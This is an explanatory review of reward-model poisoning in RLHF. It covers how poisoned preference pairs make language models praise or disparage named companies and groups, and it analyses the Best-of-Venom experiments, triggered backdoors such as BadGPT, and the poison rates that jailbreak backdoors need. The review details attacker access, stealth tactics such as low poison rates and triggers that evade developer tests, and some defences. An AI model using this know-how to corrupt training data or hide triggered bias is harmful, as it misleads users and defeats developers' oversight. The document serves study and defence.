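# Poisoned reward models that steer a language model's sentiment toward named entities

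## How a reward model shapes what a language model says, and how it could be corrupted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. Human raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score replies. The language model is then trained to produce replies that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, which followed explicit instructions more reliably than GPT-3 did.

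Reward-model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the reward model's scores. Suppose an attacker makes the reward model give higher scores to replies that praise a certain soft-drink company or disparage a certain political group. The attacker doesn't need to alter the language model directly, because the developer, acting in good faith, will train it to produce replies that score well. The target entity is the company, group or person whose image the attacker wants to change.

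### The three steps of RLHF

A pretrained model has learned to do little beyond continuing text. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate good replies to prompts, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This produces the starting version of the policy, the usual name for the language model being trained.

The second step produces the reward model. Developers take a prompt, collect two replies to it, and ask a rater to mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Prompt, replies and label together make up a preference pair. The reward model is usually a language model too, altered so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y. To connect such numbers to the raters' choices, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

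P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has about a 95% chance.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

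loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is about 0.05 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 3, and about 3.05 if the model ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap. Training therefore adjusts the model mostly on pairs it still gets wrong. This probably helps a poisoner. Ordinary preference data rarely mention any one company, so few ordinary pairs contradict a planted preference for it, and a small but consistent batch of poisoned pairs can teach the model that preference.

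Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, a single score means little by itself. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model, reports one reward model's scores on several public preference datasets. In one dataset, the chosen replies averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. Scores in the two datasets differ by about 21 points, but the gap between chosen and rejected replies is similar, at about 5 points in the first and 4 in the second. Testing for a bias toward a company therefore requires comparing the scores of matched replies with and without the praise, since a high score on a flattering reply is not evidence of bias by itself.

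*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out another weakness in the labels, which is that a pairwise comparison records which reply is better but not why. If the clearer of two replies also recommends a brand, the label rewards both the clarity and the recommendation. Such coincidences should mostly cancel out over thousands of varied pairs, but a poisoner makes the preferred replies recommend the brand more often than they would by chance.

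In the third step the policy trains against the reward model. The standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the end of step one, and β is a weight that the developer chooses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy, as the average over the policy's own replies of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). A reply that has become much more probable than it was at the start thus carries a cost, and it must earn enough extra reward to pay for it. The penalty has a practical job: *Back to Basics* (2024) notes that a policy trained on the reward alone loses coherence. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model trained, where its scores deserve some trust.

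Three procedures for this last step recur in the literature on poisoning.

- Best-of-N draws N replies from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can show that reply to the user directly, or collect the winners and fine-tune the policy on them, then repeat.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples replies, scores them and nudges the policy toward the better ones in deliberately small updates. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each step and let PPO maximise what remains.
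- Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves.

DPO rests on a piece of algebra that will be useful again below. The objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only serves to make the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best possible policy takes each reply's original probability and multiplies it by an exponential of its score. Turned round, the same equation expresses the score as β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one reply from that of another, so the Bradley-Terry formula can do without the reward model altogether. Poisoned pairs can still do their work under DPO. They act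 on the policy directly, and the developer has no separate reward model to test beforehand.

### How much of this developers still use

The reward originally came from a model of human preferences, but developers now use other sources as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sorts current rewards into trained reward models, fixed rules (such as checking a final answer against the known solution), and language models that act as judges.

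The Amazon recipe combines these in eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning and coding come next, with programs that verify the results. Instruction following and web search use a language model as judge. Only the last stage uses a learned reward model, which scores the open-ended quality of replies that no program can verify. Chang and colleagues put it last because they regard a learned reward as especially easy to game and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. The stage still had a large effect on prose, raising the policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

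So developers now rely less on learned reward models for mathematics and code, where a planted opinion about a company would rarely have appeared anyway. They still use them for conversation, advice and general writing. Some developers have changed the design. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that compares each reply with a fixed reference reply, though it too learned from preference pairs.

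The leading companies disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says that user feedback may enter training, but gives no proportions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that outsiders don't know the exact balance between human preference data and AI feedback (comparisons made by another language model) in the latest models. He adds that many new teams skip collecting human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

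Using a published reward model changes where an attacker can intervene. Chang and colleagues took the prompts for their final stage from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but discarded its labels and relied on a reward model that someone else had trained and published. Corrupted HH-RLHF labels therefore could not have affected their policy directly at that stage, but a corrupted reward model could have.

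### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can reach

The attacker in this literature has a commercial or political aim. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a marketing team that wants a language model to speak well of its own products and badly of a competitor's. The aim can involve both how often the policy mentions the target entity and whether the mentions are favourable. An attacker may want the model to praise a company whenever a user asks about it, or to mention the company in answers to questions about something else.

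Attackers differ more in their access than in their aim. The mildest assumption is that the attacker can add their own preference pairs to a dataset the developer will use. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume this, and give their attacker no control over what the developer then does with the data. An attacker may instead be able only to flip some of the preference labels, leaving the replies unchanged. One earlier attack of this kind, which Baumgärtner and colleagues review, made a reward model favour longer replies. The most powerful attacker can alter the reward model itself, or publish a corrupted one for others to download. Users, hired annotators and training platforms each provide some of this access, to different degrees.

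Poisoned preference data can also affect the policy directly, because developers often reuse the chosen replies from a preference dataset as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A poisoned pair then teaches the policy to produce the praise in the chosen reply and teaches the reward model to score that praise highly.

In theory, the attacker needs to know little. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* does not depend on knowing the size or architecture of the model that will be trained on the data. The attacker needs to expect that the dataset will be used for some form of preference training, and can check the outcome later by questioning the finished model and counting the replies that express the intended opinion.

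The attacker also needs the reward model to behave normally on everything else. A developer who sees its accuracy fall will look for the cause, so the attacker keeps the poison rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned) low. Developers usually check accuracy by holding back some ordinary preference pairs and counting how often the reward model ranks the chosen reply higher. In one of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, a clean reward model (one trained without the poisoned pairs) scored 72.6% on this test, and the poisoned ones averaged 72.7%. The held-back pairs seldom involve the target entity, so the test rarely measures the behavior that the poisoning changed.

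The stronger the bias, the easier it is to detect. A policy that praises a soft drink in answer to a question about tax returns will soon be detected, and Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that their attack sometimes went too far in this way. An attacker can hide the bias by tying it to a trigger, a condition such as a word in the prompt, so that it appears only when the trigger is present.

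### Planted bias, reward hacking and system prompts

Policies exploit flaws in their reward models even without an attacker's help. Researchers call this reward hacking. The policy finds a feature that raises the score without improving the reply, and training reinforces it. Fixed reward rules can be exploited in the same way. In the web-search stage of the Amazon recipe, the reward at first included a small bonus for presenting an answer in the required format. The policy learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching, so Chang and colleagues removed it.

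A poisoned reward model works the same way, except that, as Baumgärtner and colleagues put it, an adversary has added the shortcut on purpose. Accidental flaws tend to concern general features such as length or flattery, which developers know to look for, and they often make replies visibly worse. With a planted flaw, the attacker chooses the subject and has a strong incentive to attach the flaw to replies that are otherwise good, so remedies aimed at quality may miss it.

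Deliberate poisoning and accidental bias can produce the same reward scores. If raters happened to like a company, or the better replies in a dataset happened to mention it, a reward model trained on that data would favour the company without anyone intending it. Determining whether someone intended the bias therefore requires evidence about where the data came from, in addition to the scores.

Bias can also come from a system prompt, the instructions that a product's operator places before every conversation. An operator can use it to make an assistant promote the operator's own goods, and a user would have trouble telling the result from a poisoned model. But the prompt affects only that product, and the bias should disappear when the operator deletes the instruction. Poisoning changes the policy's weights, the numbers set during training, so everyone who runs the model receives the bias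 and no one can find it by reading the system prompt.

### How a small preference grows: illustrative arithmetic

The formulas above allow a rough estimate of how far a corrupted reward model could move a policy. The figures in this part are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that, after supervised fine-tuning, the policy speaks favourably of the target entity in 1% of its replies and is equally likely to do so on every prompt.

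Suppose that 1% of a policy's replies mention an entity favourably, and that the reward model always ranks those replies above any others. In best-of-N sampling with N = 32, the selected reply contains a favourable mention whenever at least one of the 32 samples does. The chance that none does is 0.99³², or about 72.5%, so the selected reply contains a favourable mention for about 27% of prompts. If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected replies, and the policy reproduces that share, the second round starts from about 27% instead of 1%. The chance that all 32 samples lack a favourable mention falls to roughly 3 in 100,000, so almost every reply selected in the second round praises the entity.

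The objective with the KL penalty has a milder effect. Suppose the reward model predicts a 95% chance that a favourable mention beats another reply, and that all favourable mentions have this same advantage over all other replies. Inverting the sigmoid gives a score gap of log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94. The exact solution quoted earlier then multiplies the odds of a favourable mention by exp(2.94 / β). With β = 1 the multiplier is 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, and the share of favourable mentions rises from 1% to about 16%. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is 19 squared, or 361, and the share reaches about 78%. Developers choose β for stability, but it also determines whether the bias has a minor effect on the output or dominates it.

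The starting share of replies that favour the entity matters as much as the gap. The table repeats the calculation for a starting share of 5%, which could occur if the supervised fine-tuning data also contained poisoned examples.

| Favourable share at the start | Selected by best-of-32, first round | KL objective, β = 1 | KL objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 27% | about 16% | about 78% |
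| 5% | about 81% | 50% | 95% |

Real training differs from these figures in several ways, most of which reduce the effect. The figures assume that all flattering replies share the same fixed advantage, but in practice some are clumsy and score badly, and with 31 competitors, at least one may be good enough to win despite the bias. The exact solution also assumes that training runs to completion, but developers usually stop well before that.

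The result also depends on favourable mentions being spread evenly across prompts. If the same 1% overall came from a tenth of the prompts, each with a 10% chance of a favourable mention, the first round of best-of-32 would select a response containing one for just under 10% of all prompts. That share could not exceed 10% until the policy began to produce favourable mentions on other subjects.

The 95% in the calculation is a probability that the reward model assigns to a single comparison. Experimenters usually report something else, the share of test pairs in which the poisoned reply gets the higher score. A reward model can reach 95% on that measure with tiny score gaps. Such gaps would hardly change a policy trained under a KL penalty, but they would still decide a best-of-N selection.

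The arithmetic shows that the two quantities work together. A reward model can only reinforce praise that the policy sometimes produces, and it must score that praise higher for the policy to produce it more often. Baumgärtner and colleagues found rough thresholds for both. With one exception, their attacks failed when the poisoned reward model ranked the planted reply above the originally preferred one in fewer than 82.8% of test pairs. All of their attacks succeeded when the policy already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples after supervised fine-tuning.

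## The Best-of-Venom experiment on six organisations and groups

The two thresholds above come from the experiment that started this line of research. Baumgärtner and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Google DeepMind, poisoned two public preference datasets and tracked the planted opinions through supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and three rounds of best-of-N. Earlier attacks on RLHF had targeted reply length, refusal of harmful requests or accuracy in classifying text. This attack targeted the sentiment a policy expresses toward named companies and groups, and it needed no trigger word.

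The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion. Google released both in 2022, and both fall far short of the models companies deploy in 2026. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose moderately sized models to keep training affordable. They expected other models to give similar results but left testing this to later work.

### The data and the planted pairs

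The experiment used a subset of about 44,000 pairs on helpfulness from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic compiled from conversations with an assistant. The other dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), has about 349,000 pairs of answers to 39,000 questions on Reddit, and uses readers' votes instead of a rater's judgement.

The targets were the anti-fascist movement Antifa, Coca-Cola, the drug company Pfizer, the reproductive-health organisation Planned Parenthood, refugees, and the oil company Shell. For each target, one attack planted praise and another planted criticism. With two datasets, that made 24 combinations, each with its own poisoned reward model and policy.

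PaLM 2, another Google language model, wrote the planted replies by reworking good replies from the datasets to include an opinion of the target. The opinion was usually unrelated to the question. For example, an answer about preventing wrinkles ended with an added remark about Coca-Cola and thirst.

The attackers added 2,000 poisoned pairs to HH-RLHF, or 4.6% of its size, and 3,500 to SHP, or 1%. They also added planted replies to the supervised fine-tuning data, at rates of 2.3% for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. The two SHP rates differ because each Reddit question has about nine preference pairs but supplies only one reply for fine-tuning. The 1% poison rate for SHP therefore understates how much planted text the policy trained on.

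In at least half of the poisoned pairs, a planted reply that names the target in the wanted tone beats a reply that lost the original comparison. These pairs teach the reward model that such mentions are good. In other pairs, the planted reply beats one that names the target in the opposite tone, which teaches the model which tone to prefer. In the remaining pairs, a reply that lost the original comparison beats the one with the opposite tone, so the model should learn to rank a mention in that tone below no mention.

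Reward models trained without any replies that mentioned the target in the opposite tone to the one the attacker wanted learned to reward any mention of the target, whatever its tone. When the attacker wanted praise, such a model ranked a reply that mentioned the target critically above the originally preferred reply in about 99% of HH-RLHF test pairs.

### What the poison changed in the reward models

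The table below gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the first reply above the second, averaged over the six targets and both sentiments. A "planted" reply names the target in the tone the attacker wants, and an "opposite" reply names it in the other tone.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally preferred over rejected | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
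| Planted over originally preferred | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| Planted over opposite | 49.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| Originally preferred over opposite | 77.8% | 78.7% | 35.3% | 70.9% |
| Rejected over opposite | 42.3% | 61.1% | 20.1% | 53.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets.

The main result, in the second row, is that the poisoned reward models preferred planted replies to the originally preferred ones almost nine times in ten, although they had never trained on that exact comparison. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model preferred the planted reply in only 22.2% of pairs. The originals there were already assistant-style replies, and adding an irrelevant remark about an oil company presumably made them worse.

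On SHP, the clean reward model already scored the planted replies higher in 64.7% of pairs. This held whether the replies praised the target (62.1%) or criticised it (67.4%), so their sentiment can't explain the higher scores. PaLM 2 probably writes tidier answers than most Reddit users, and the reward model may have scored its replies higher for that reason.

Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude from the gap between clean and poisoned models that only the poisoned data can explain the high figures. The gap does support an effect of poisoning on both datasets, but the size of the effect is the difference between the clean and poisoned figures, which is 66 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 25 on SHP. Quoted alone, the 89.8% for SHP greatly overstates the attack's effect. However, the SHP figure could have risen by only 35 points before reaching 100%, and it rose by 25 at a much lower poison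 rate.

The claim that the reward models became sensitive to sentiment also needs checking against the clean model. Baumgärtner and colleagues cite as evidence that the poisoned models often preferred a good ordinary reply without the target's name over a mention in the opposite tone. On HH-RLHF, however, the clean model did this about as often (77.8% against 78.7%). In the runs that planted praise, the share fell from 86.1% to 82.0% after poisoning. The opposite-tone pairs in the training data evidently stopped the new preference for the name from spreading to mentions in the unwanted tone, but they didn't make the reward model penalise such mentions more than before.

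On SHP, the same figure doubled from 35.3% to 70.9%, though unevenly. The reward model that learned to favour praise of Coca-Cola still ranked criticism of Coca-Cola above a good ordinary reply in about 77% of pairs.

The comparison of planted with opposite replies is better evidence because PaLM 2 wrote both replies and both name the target, so differences in style largely cancel out. The clean models chose the wanted tone about half the time on both datasets, and the poisoned ones chose it about 92% of the time. On HH-RLHF, the clean model leaned toward praise, which the average hides. It preferred the positive reply in 64.4% of pairs when praise was the wanted tone, but the negative reply in only 35.0% when criticism was. After poisoning, the figures were 95.5% and 88.2%, so the reward models learned the sentiment in both directions.

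The poisoned reward models learned the target names less precisely. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target in the planted replies with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, BP for Shell or migrants for refugees. The poisoned models still ranked the altered reply above the originally preferred one in 63.8% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP, compared with 87.8% and 89.8% for the original names. They stress this drop, which shows that the name mattered, but the rates remain well above the clean baselines for the original names. If clean reward models treat the substitutes about the same as the original names, then roughly 42 of the 66 percentage points gained through poisoning on HH-RLHF remained after the substitution, as did about 11 of the 25 on SHP.

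In one case the company's name seems to have made no difference. The SHP reward model trained to favour criticism of Coca-Cola scored the planted reply higher in 87.1% of pairs, and in 86.9% when the same reply was about Pepsi instead. A company that poisoned data in its own favour might also help its competitors, and a tester who used a rival brand as a neutral control would underestimate the bias.

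Length is another possible confound, because adding an opinion usually made the short HH-RLHF replies longer. Always picking the longer reply would choose the planted one in 76.8% of pairs. The clean reward model chose it in 22.2%, so it clearly did not follow that rule. A poisoned model could have learned to reward length, but then the near-identical replies with a substitute name should have scored almost as well as the planted ones. Length may explain part of the effect on HH-RLHF but explains little of it on SHP, where the longer reply is the planted one in only 56.8% of pairs.

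On HH-RLHF, halving the number of poisoned pairs weakened the control over sentiment much more than the preference for replies that named the target. The preference for planted over originally preferred replies fell only from 87.8% to 86.2%, while the preference for the wanted tone fell from 91.9% to 57.5%. Using a smaller reward model from the same family didn't prevent the attack. On HH-RLHF, the smaller model learned to favour praise almost as strongly as the larger one (93.4% against 95.2%), but it learned to favour criticism much less strongly (53.8% against 80.4%).

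### What the policies wrote after three rounds

Each policy went through three rounds of best-of-32 against its poisoned reward model. The table shows the share of test prompts for which, after the third round, the top-ranked reply named the target in the intended tone.

| Target | HH-RLHF, praise | HH-RLHF, criticism | SHP, praise | SHP, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0% | 55.7% | 99.7% | 38.9% |
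| Coca-Cola | 99.9% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Pfizer | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 18.4% |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5% | 75.2% | 96.3% | 1.2% |
| Refugees | 99.7% | 1.9% | 33.9% | 16.4% |
| Shell | 99.9% | 52.2% | 93.4% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share grows over the rounds and reaches at least 10% by the end. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, 11 with praise and 7 with criticism. In nine of the praise runs, more than 95% of the top-ranked replies praised the target. (The paper counts ten, apparently including Shell on SHP, where 95.2% of replies named the company but only 93.4% did so favourably.) The five failed attempts at criticism all ended at 3% or less.

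These percentages reflect both the policy and the reward model's selection among its replies. A user who received a single unselected reply would probably see the target mentioned less often, especially in the runs that ended in the middle of the range. The test prompts also came from the same general datasets, so they seldom concerned the target. The experiment measured how readily the policy mentions a company unprompted, not how it responds to questions about that company.

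Praise sometimes increased steeply from round to round. On HH-RLHF, the rate of praise for refugees was 3.1% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% in successive rounds. The first increase was smaller than the previous section's arithmetic would suggest. If the initial 3.1% had been spread evenly over prompts and mentions had always been selected over other responses, best-of-32 would have raised the rate to about 63% in the first round. Presumably some of the policy's early mentions scored badly or were clustered on a few subjects.

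An attacker who controls only the data can't choose how many rounds the developer runs. Praise for refugees appeared in a fifth of the replies after one round and in nearly all of them after three. A developer would easily notice praise that frequent. When asked what size of breathing tube would suit a polar bear, a policy trained to praise Pfizer repeated a sentence about the quality of the company's medicines three times.

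The table's one failed attempt at praise was the SHP policy trained to praise Coca-Cola, which ended at 6.1%, up from 3.2% after fine-tuning but below the 10% bar for success. One of its replies gave ordinary instructions for baking chicken wings and ended by suggesting a cold Coca-Cola with them. A model that added such a remark to one in sixteen answers may be more useful to an advertiser than one that did it every time, and it would be much harder to catch. The 10% bar suits a study of whether poison spreads, but it is a poor measure of commercial value or danger.

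### Why criticism was harder to plant

On HH-RLHF, the reward models started with a stronger bias against criticism. Clean models ranked planted criticism above the originally preferred reply in 13.9% of pairs, compared with 30.5% for planted praise. Poisoning raised these rates to 80.4% for criticism and 95.2% for praise. In the six criticism runs on this dataset, the final share largely tracked how often the reward model ranked the planted reply higher. It was above 50% when the reward model did so in at least 82.8% of pairs, and no more than 11.2% when it did so in fewer than 78%.

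A general bias toward positive words in reward models may contribute to the difficulty of planting criticism. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored single tokens as answers to a prompt, and found that tokens with positive sentiment scored higher. In eight of the ten, the score also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive tokens than among negative ones. But the prompt was a question about the greatest thing ever, which invites a positive answer, and one-word replies are very different from a paragraph that disparages a company. The finding is therefore compatible with the difficulty but does little to explain it.

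The SHP results count against a purely reward-based explanation. The clean SHP reward model slightly favoured criticism, and after poisoning the two sentiments were almost level (91.2% for praise, 88.5% for criticism). Yet the attack failed for three of the six targets when it promoted criticism, and for only one when it promoted praise.

Part of the difference was visible before the first training round. After supervised fine-tuning, the wanted mention appeared in an average of about 19% of replies in the six praise runs on SHP and about 6% in the criticism runs. On HH-RLHF the averages were about 10% and 1%. The fine-tuning data contained the same number of planted replies in each case, so the policy either learned criticism less readily or wrote it in a form that the reward model didn't score highly. The policy also didn't always keep to a negative tone. By the third round on HH-RLHF,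 99.8% of its replies in the run against Planned Parenthood named the organisation, but PaLM 2, which labelled tone with roughly 90% accuracy overall, classed only 75.2% as critical.

Baumgärtner and colleagues looked at how the reward models ranked all 32 samples for each prompt. In successful attacks, replies with the planted opinion ranked at the top, even when only one or two of the 32 contained it. In failed attacks, such as criticism of Shell on SHP, these replies were spread much more evenly through the ranking. They conjecture that the policy's critical replies differed from the PaLM 2 text used to train the reward model, so the reward model didn't recognise them as text it should score highly.

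That would explain why the share of critical replies in the Shell run fell from 5.3% after fine-tuning to 3.0% at the end, even though the reward model scored planted criticism above the original reply in 91.6% of test pairs. The 91.6% was measured on replies by a stronger model, while the best-of-N rounds depended on how the reward model scored replies by FLAN-T5.

A much later experiment found a similar gap between preferring criticism and writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models on preference pairs, 10% of which favoured a reply with a negative view of AI over a similar reply without one. Both models expressed the negative view more often on new prompts, but the preference they had learned carried over only partly to their own writing. The experiment did not plant praise for comparison, so it supports the general point that a model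 can learn a preference more strongly than it expresses it in writing, but does not show that this gap is larger for criticism than for praise.

### The two thresholds

Baumgärtner and colleagues arrived at the 82.8% and 5.3% figures by comparing the final results with how strongly each reward model preferred planted replies and with how often each fine-tuned policy already produced the wanted mention. Both measures correlated positively with the final results, and the correlation with the reward model's preference grew stronger over the rounds.

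The 82.8% figure is based on very few cases, since only four of the 24 runs fell below it, all of them attempts at criticism. Three of the four failed. The fourth, criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, passed the 10% bar although the reward model preferred the planted reply in only 71.4% of pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues note this exception and add that more rounds might let other weakly poisoned reward models succeed. Three of the 20 runs at or above 82.8% also failed, including praise for Coca-Cola on SHP, where the reward model preferred the planted reply in 94.0% of pairs.

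All 12 runs in which the policy's starting share was above 5.3% succeeded. Of the 12 that started at or below 5.3%, six succeeded and six failed. The successes included the run for refugees that went from 3.1% to 99.7%.

There is also some doubt about what the 5.3% counts. The paper describes it as a share of the fine-tuned policy's samples, but it equals the starting value for criticism of Shell on SHP in a results table whose later entries count top-ranked replies. Other starting values in that table look too high for unselected samples. Praise for Shell on SHP starts at 31.1%, although planted replies made up only 5.1% of the fine-tuning data, and a policy would normally reproduce roughly the share it was trained on. If the reward model had already picked the best of 32 replies at this stage, the policy's unselected share was lower, perhaps far lower, and the threshold doesn't measure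 how often an untouched model must mention a company.

The correlations also do not separate the influence of the reward model from that of fine-tuning, because every run poisoned both with replies from the same source. Planted replies that were easy to learn could have strengthened both influences. The praise runs on HH-RLHF combined strong reward-model preferences with relatively high starting shares, so some of each correlation may reflect the difference between praise and criticism. The paper gives only one result for each combination, so it does not show how much results would vary if the same run were repeated.

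Baumgärtner and colleagues nevertheless use the 5.3% to predict what would happen if an attacker could poison only the reward model. They suggest that the attack would probably work only for an entity that a clean policy already mentions often enough. The reasoning is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because they didn't train a policy with clean fine-tuning data against a poisoned reward model. The six successes below 5.3% also suggest that the threshold, if there is one, is lower.

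*RLHFPoison* (2023), the earlier attack on reply length, tested part of this situation. It started from a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on clean data and corrupted only the preference labels used for the reward model. PPO training then produced a policy that wrote longer replies, so poisoning the reward model alone can change a policy's behaviour. But length is an easy target because any policy writes some replies that are longer than others, so the reward model always has something to reinforce. A policy may never mention Pfizer in an answer about bread, which would leave the reward model with no mentions to reinforce.

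Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, also kept the fine-tuning data clean. They poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF preference pairs so that chosen replies named a company or a political subject, and trained 22 models with DPO. Averaged over four targets, the increase in how often a model named the target ranged from less than 1 to about 82 percentage points across models. They used a trigger in the attack and counted mentions regardless of tone.

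Clean fine-tuning data did not protect the more susceptible of those models. However, DPO directly raises the probability of the planted replies relative to the rejected ones, so the policy doesn't first have to generate a mention on its own, as it does under best-of-N or PPO. The same poison had almost no effect on one model and dominated the replies of another, which also weakens the expectation that FLAN-T5 is representative of other models.

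### A clean reward model as a filter

Baumgärtner and colleagues came closer to directly testing the reverse case, in which only the fine-tuning data contain poison. They used a clean reward model to select among replies written by their poisoned policies. After supervised fine-tuning and after the first best-of-N round, the clean model rarely selected a reply that named the target, even when such replies were available and the poisoned reward model had ranked them first. It began to select them only when most of the available replies named the target.

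Best-of-Venom therefore recommends obtaining the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least taking the reward-model data and the fine-tuning data from different sources. An attacker who reaches only the fine-tuning data can still teach the policy some planted remarks, but selection by the reward model should make them less frequent. These precautions matter because the planted replies closely resemble the originals and are hard to remove from a dataset beforehand.

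The test supports the advice most directly for replies written after supervised fine-tuning. The later policies had already trained on winners chosen by the poisoned reward model, so their replies reflect an attack on both stages. No policy trained on the clean reward model's choices. Doing so over several rounds might have reduced the planted remarks further each time, which would make the protection stronger than the test suggests, but nobody ran that experiment.

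Baumgärtner and colleagues explain the result by saying that the clean reward model does not favour planted replies. That fits HH-RLHF, where it scored the original reply higher in nearly four out of five pairs, but on SHP it scored the planted reply higher in about two out of three. The policy's own mentions were probably clumsier than PaLM 2's, which would make a clean reward model more likely to reject them. A more capable policy might write them well enough to be chosen. This protection depends on the reward model scoring the planted remark as unhelpful, but a relevant, well-written recommendation may be helpful.

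Using separate sources also gives less protection against an attacker who gains access to the reward-model data. If the fine-tuning data are clean, the policy should seldom mention the target in answers about other subjects, so the reward model has few mentions to reinforce. But when a user asks about the target, every sampled reply will name it, some more favourably than others, and a poisoned reward model could give the most flattering reply the highest score each time. Best-of-Venom did not test such questions, so its advice protects better against unprompted advertising than against slanted answers about the target. A developer who downloads a finished reward model has in practice separated the two sources, but depends on whoever trained it.

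## Preferences that appear only when a trigger is present

A trigger can hide a bias that would otherwise be as easy to notice as the praise planted in *Best-of-Venom*. The attacker plants the preference only in pairs whose prompts contain the trigger. The reward model then scores other prompts much as a clean model would, but its preference changes when the trigger appears. A policy trained with this reward model can learn the same conditional preference, and it then behaves normally in the developer's tests unless they include the trigger.

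### Sentiment labels for film reviews

*BadGPT* (2023) considers a developer who downloads a reward model from an attacker. Shi, Liu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as the reward model on IMDB film reviews, with a poison rate of 10%. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.47%, against 92.72% for a clean reward model, and its attack success rate with the trigger was 97.23%. They then used this reward model to train GPT-2 with PPO. The trained GPT-2 had 92.64% accuracy on ordinary reviews and a 98.37% attack success rate.

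These figures concern sentiment labels. The policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger made it label a hostile review positive. Such an answer misstates the reviewer's opinion but doesn't praise the film. The attack had no target entity and worked the same way whatever the film was.

Like reply length, the task was also easy to corrupt because the policy had only two possible answers and already gave both regularly. The success rates in *BadGPT* therefore show that a reward model can transmit a triggered behaviour, but they don't indicate how often a policy would praise a company.

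### How much poison each stage needs

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) separately measured the effect of poisoned feedback on the reward model and on the policy. They assumed a hostile annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the worse of two replies as the better one. The attack aimed to undo safety training rather than promote anyone, but its poison rates are still informative.

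Before poisoning, a LLaMA-2 reward model with 7 billion parameters ranked 73.3% of triggered test pairs correctly. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs (212 pairs) lowered this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. A model that reversed all of its original rankings would score about 27%, so the reversal at 5% was nearly complete. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% even with 10% of the training pairs poisoned.

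The policy needed more poisoned data. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only once the poison rate reached 5%, for both the 7 and 13 billion parameter policies. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the data instead of one, though the effect was weaker. The same rate was also enough if the attacker kept to a single topic, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics.

Rando and Tramèr explain the difference by what the attacker controls. The attacker chooses the prompts and labels the reward model learns from, but not the replies the policy writes during PPO, so the policy has to produce the behaviour the attacker wants before the reward model can reward it. More poison helps because it makes the reward model more confident in the wrong preference and puts more triggered prompts into PPO. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest raters often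 disagree.

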